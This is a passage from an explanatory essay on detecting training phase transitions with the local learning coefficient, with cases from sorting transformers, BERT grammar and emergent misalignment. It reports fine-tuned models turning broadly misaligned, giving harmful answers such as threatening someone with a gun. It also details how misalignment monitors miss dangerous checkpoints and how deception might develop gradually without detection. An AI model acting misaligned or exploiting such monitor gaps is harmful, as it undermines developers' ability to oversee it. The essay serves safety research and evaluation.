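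| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Average accuracy on left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | – | – | 0.310 |
| more "almost nested" | up for nesting | up for nesting, almost none for counting | 0.004 |
| more "almost equal" | up for counting | down for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

Both datasets steered training in the intended direction, but the second did so by making the nesting solution simpler instead of making the counting solution more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of very small changes.

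Another possible explanation lies in the sequences. A path that stays mostly below zero breaks the nesting rule in an obvious way, so a nesting model can reject it easily. A counting model has the harder task of detecting that the totals differ by two.

Someone who looked only at the final accuracy would have counted two successes for the theory. Two predictions about direction would both come true by chance one time in four. Wang and Murfet found the mistake only because they also measured the step in between, and tests on induction heads should include such a measurement where possible.

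The LLC did better than the susceptibilities here. In both cases, when the LLC was measured on the new data, the difference between the two solutions shifted in favour of the one that training then produced more often. This is evidence that the LLC contains information about a model that the loss does not. But the experiment compared finished models, so it doesn't show that the LLC could have detected when a model settled on one rule.

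### A clear stage and a gradual one

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, followed the LLC through training in a model small enough for its heads to be read directly. It has one layer with two heads and no MLPs, and it sorts lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. For each head they computed the matrix

$$W_{OV} = W_E\, W_V\, W_O\, W_U$$

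where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors back into scores for tokens. An entry in row $i$ and column $j$ shows how much attending to number $i$ raises the score of number $j$. A head that copies numbers has high values on the diagonal, so a picture of the matrix shows which numbers it copies.

The model went through three stages. It learned to sort in the first hundred steps, as the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. A flat period followed, during which both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. The heads then divided the ranges between them. The LLC fell during this last stage, even without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights and might otherwise have explained the simplification.

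The result supports the LLC as a detector, because the pictures of the heads confirm a change that also appeared in the LLC. But the LLC rose while induction heads formed and fell while these heads specialised, so a user who had learned from induction heads to look for a rise would have missed the specialisation. The specialisation also showed up in simpler measures. The loss on ordinary lists fell again, and so did the combined rank of the heads' matrices, which Urdshals and Urdshals used to mark the start of the stage.

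When the same model was trained on lists whose numbers lay closer together (an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7), it developed a further structure. One head stopped copying and began to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to. Heads that suppress copying also exist in GPT-2. In the sorting model, the range of numbers that the head copied shrank gradually before it switched to suppression. There is no particular reason to expect a method that looks for plateaus to detect such a change, although the final structure is as real as an induction head.

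### Grammar in a masked language model

The transition most similar to induction-head formation occurs in BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT with three random seeds and tracked what it learned about grammar. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to the word it depends on, such as from an adjective to its noun. To measure this, the researchers used the heads' attention to predict the grammatical links in sentences and counted how many were correct.

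The score jumped in every run, and the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Shortly after the jump, the model also began to improve abruptly at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues call the first change the structure onset and the second the capabilities onset. They located each with the formula

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \Big( \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big] \Big)$$

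which picks the point where a curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply. This formula dates a known change well, but it can't serve as a detector because every curve has a sharpest bend. Without a threshold, it would also return a date for a run in which nothing happened.

Intrinsic dimension, a measure of complexity, also changed around the transition in BERT. It estimates how many independent directions a cloud of points fills. It fell for most of training, with a steep drop just before the structure onset, and rose between the two onsets. Intrinsic dimension is a different quantity from the LLC, so this result doesn't count as a success for the LLC, but it suggests that a general measure of complexity can register a transition other than induction. BERT would make a good second test for the LLC because the transition is abrupt, has independent measurements and shows in the loss, but involves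 a different structure in a different kind of model.

Chen and colleagues also intervened in training by adding a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows.

| Training | Loss | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
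| structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed, neither onset was clearly visible. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. But the model still reached an accuracy of 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it can learn much of the grammar in some other way. The penalty may also have harmed other functions of the same attention links.

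The other rows give reason for caution about predicting behaviour from structure. Promoting the structure did not improve grammar and made the model worse overall, and the amount of structure did not correlate with ability across random seeds. A researcher who detected the structure onset could therefore have inferred that a new ability was probably coming, but not how good the model would be.

The order of the two onsets suggests that structural measurements might give early warning. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) proposes this as a general hypothesis. It measures how much of the loss's sensitivity lies in the directions that represent a given concept, and predicts that sensitivity concentrates there before the largest improvements in behaviour. The evidence from induction heads is mixed. Composition between heads began well before induction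 did, but the signal in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* came just after the heads had begun to form.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

All of these cases come from training a model from scratch, but one of the most discussed safety-related transitions happens in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a narrower dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

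Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone they trusted had betrayed them. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would confront the person with a gun.

Researchers disagree about whether this change is abrupt. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats such transitions as established. It relies on a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues, who reported that models learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, but other results are less clear.

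Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to the control's until step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the coding task, and then fell sharply. In other runs, the last safe checkpoint came as late as step 36. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead, misalignment appeared much earlier relative to learning the task. They also cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch, which found that alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

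These dates depend partly on the number of answers per checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its difference from the control is not statistically significant. With more answers, smaller differences would become significant and the onset would move earlier, even with the same models.

The scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. Several studies count an answer as misaligned if another language model gives it an alignment score below 30 out of 100. Suppose the average score falls steadily from 90 to 10 during training, and individual scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5. The share of misaligned answers then rises from 2% to 98% while the average falls from 40 to 20, which takes only a quarter of the training. A plot of the share alone would show a sharp transition, even though the average score fell at a constant rate.

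In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a local minimum with the same training loss but better behaviour elsewhere. They found no convincing example. In the bracket task, by contrast, training could end in either of two distinct solutions with equal loss. If fine-tuning has no such alternatives, a theory of jumps between competing solutions may not apply there. But a search of one task with a few schedules is only weak evidence that there are none.

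The next table compares these events with the induction transition.

| | Induction | Grammar in BERT | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | early in training | early in training | early or late in fine-tuning |
| Abrupt? | yes | yes | disputed |
| Shows in the training loss? | yes | yes | poorly |
| Reward in the data | direct and frequent | direct and frequent | indirect, since the data are about one topic |
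| Location | a few heads | heads for particular grammatical relations | one direction may be enough in some models |
| Independent test | prefix matching | grammatical links and sentence pairs | answers scored by a judge |

Emergent misalignment lacks most of the features that make induction easy to detect, so the second premise of the argument is weak there.

### Methods tried on emergent misalignment

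Turner and colleagues used a very small form of fine-tuning. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training changes only a small added matrix, called an adapter. At rank 1, this matrix is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so researchers can follow the direction of a single vector $v_t$ through training. They compared the path shortly before step $t$ with the path shortly after it:

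$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

$c_t$ is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line, 0 when it turns at a right angle, and 1 when it reverses, so a peak marks a sudden change of direction.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the signal with Qwen2.5-14B. They trained it first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the first phase, $c_t$ peaked near step 200, but the peak did not match a change in the misalignment scores. In later phases, $c_t$ had no comparable peak, only irregular waves. The size of the gradient, which Turner and colleagues had found to spike at the transition, also gave no clear signal.

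This counts against using the turn as a general detector, but the test has weaknesses. Rao and colleagues compare the peak from rank-1 training with misalignment scores from a larger rank-32 adapter. Their first experiments were also flawed because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. In those runs, the model stayed aligned when they tried to make it misaligned again. After they matched the lengths, it did become misaligned again. If the $c_t$ curves come from the first experiments, a missing peak in the last phase would be a correct result.

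The most thorough test of a detector is in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues. Their method looks at a model's internal vectors:

1. Before fine-tuning, run the model with instructions to show a trait, such as honesty or harmlessness, and with instructions to show its opposite. The difference between the average internal vectors gives a direction $d_t$ for that trait.
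2. At each checkpoint $k$, run 115 neutral prompts and average the internal vectors to get $\bar h^{(k)}$.
3. Compute how far the model has moved along each of seven trait directions:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

4. Use a statistical model, fitted on earlier runs, to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

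On datasets not used for fitting, the best version of the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 5 of 251 safe ones. A version that used only the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor raised no alarm in any of the 12 runs that stayed below the 6% threshold. By the calculation used for the induction-head runs, this supports a false-alarm rate of at most 22% per run.

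Nghiem and colleagues also included the kind of control that the LLC studies lack, training models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the four models, training on the harmless answers moved the model at least about two thirds as far along the trait directions as training on the dangerous ones. The monitor still gave few false alarms because it uses the pattern across the seven traits as well as the distance moved.

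The monitor gives little advance warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before misaligned answers passed 6%. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in the other four it did so afterwards. The threshold is also a convention, so the monitor detects a level of misalignment but does not show that the model went through a transition.

The researchers' results on a new model are a direct test of arguing from known cases to unknown ones. They compared several statistical models for the last step.

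| | Dangerous checkpoints missed on familiar models | Missed on Qwen 14B without refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (flexible) | 1.8% | 100% |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 16.6% | 34.5% |

The version of the monitor that did best on familiar models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a new one, Qwen 14B. Refitting it with labelled Qwen 14B runs cut the misses to 16.4%. The monitor did much better on Phi-4, which also has 14 billion weights, but it failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. Scores on known cases are therefore a poor guide to which version of a method will work elsewhere, especially if users chose the version for its score.

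Unlike this monitor, the LLC and susceptibilities don't need labelled examples of misalignment. That makes them more attractive for detecting unknown changes, but it doesn't show that they would work better. No published study appears to have tracked the LLC through the onset of emergent misalignment. Such a study could use the matched harmless and dangerous datasets as controls, and could estimate a refined LLC for the adapter alone.

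### Could dangerous behaviour develop without a transition?

Sceptics doubt that the behaviours people worry about will appear as transitions. A model might learn deception, for example, through small changes across a large share of its weights, which would add up to a smooth change even if each one is abrupt.

The whole-model LLC could miss the development of a behaviour that depends on many small structures. Suppose there are 100 such structures, each adding 0.1 to the LLC, and they form one after another over 10,000 steps. The LLC rises by 10 in total, slightly more than it did while induction heads formed in the two-layer model. But the rise is steady, and each increase of 0.1 is far smaller than the estimation noise, which was probably around 1 in that model. A method that looks for plateaus would detect no transition. The gradual change in the sorting model shows that real structures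 can form without a clear boundary.

Sceptics also question whether such methods are needed when researchers could test the model's behaviour at every checkpoint. Induction heads in the two-layer model took thousands of steps to develop, so even the abrupt transitions leave plenty of time for ordinary tests. The S-shaped curves may only show that several parts are useful together, as in the toy model of Singh and colleagues, in which case the LLC might add little to a well-chosen behavioural test.

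Defenders of the approach reply that a behavioural test works only if someone has thought of the behaviour to test. The LLC can be measured without knowing the behaviour in advance, so it might show researchers where to look. Defenders expect transitions to come in many sizes, with the largest easiest to detect, and hope to detect smaller ones by measuring the LLC for one component or one kind of data at a time. This refined LLC has already helped researchers find the multigram circuit. Defenders also argue that sudden changes deserve special attention because gradual ones give people time to see how a model is changing.

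The reply is a reasonable case for further research, but anyone who makes it concedes a good deal. If there is a gap between large, obvious transitions and the small ones that matter for safety, success on induction heads shows only that the method works on the large, obvious ones. Refined measurements also require choosing a component and data, which is hard without some idea of what to look for. Emergent misalignment doesn't settle the dispute. In some models a single direction seems to be enough to produce it, which suggests a compact change, but there is only weak evidence that the change is sudden.

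### What to do after a report, and after silence

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, an explanatory post, ends with a question about the LLC. One can plot it during training and notice that something has changed, "but what then?" The best-supported answer is to inspect the model around that point. Researchers can save more checkpoints there, compare the heads before and after, run a wider set of behavioural tests, and retrain with altered data to see whether the change disappears. If the signal was a false alarm, they lose some time and computation.

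Developers have another practical reason to know when a transition is under way. Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical structure in their models during training, and got the worst models when they lifted the suppression in the middle of a different transition. Lifting it earlier or later did less damage. If this holds more widely, developers should avoid changing the training settings while a model is reorganising.

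A report of a transition doesn't show whether the model has become more or less safe. The LLC moved in opposite directions for induction heads and the sorting heads, and neither change was harmful. Wang and Murfet write that the link between the quantities they measure and safety-related behaviour needs further study. Barez and colleagues likewise separate developmental interpretability, which is meant to explain how behaviour develops, from research meant to forecast and control it.

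A negative result is even weaker evidence. When the method reports nothing, the odds that the transition occurred are multiplied by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. With the earlier prior of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the odds become $(1-d)/8.55$.

| Detection rate for the new transition | Chance after a report | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, as for induction heads at worst | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

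If the method is poor at detecting the new kind of transition, a positive result still nearly doubles the chance that one occurred, but a negative result leaves that chance almost unchanged. The false-alarm rate is also easier to measure than the detection rate, because researchers can estimate it without having seen the new transition. To estimate the detection rate, they need examples of the transition or must assume that it resembles one they know.

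A developer who treats a flat LLC curve as reassurance relies entirely on that assumption. The curve could be flat because nothing changed, or because a change was gradual, fell between two checkpoints, or hardly affected the loss on the data used for the estimate. Success on induction heads does not rule out any of the last three explanations, so a flat curve is not a reason to skip behavioural tests.
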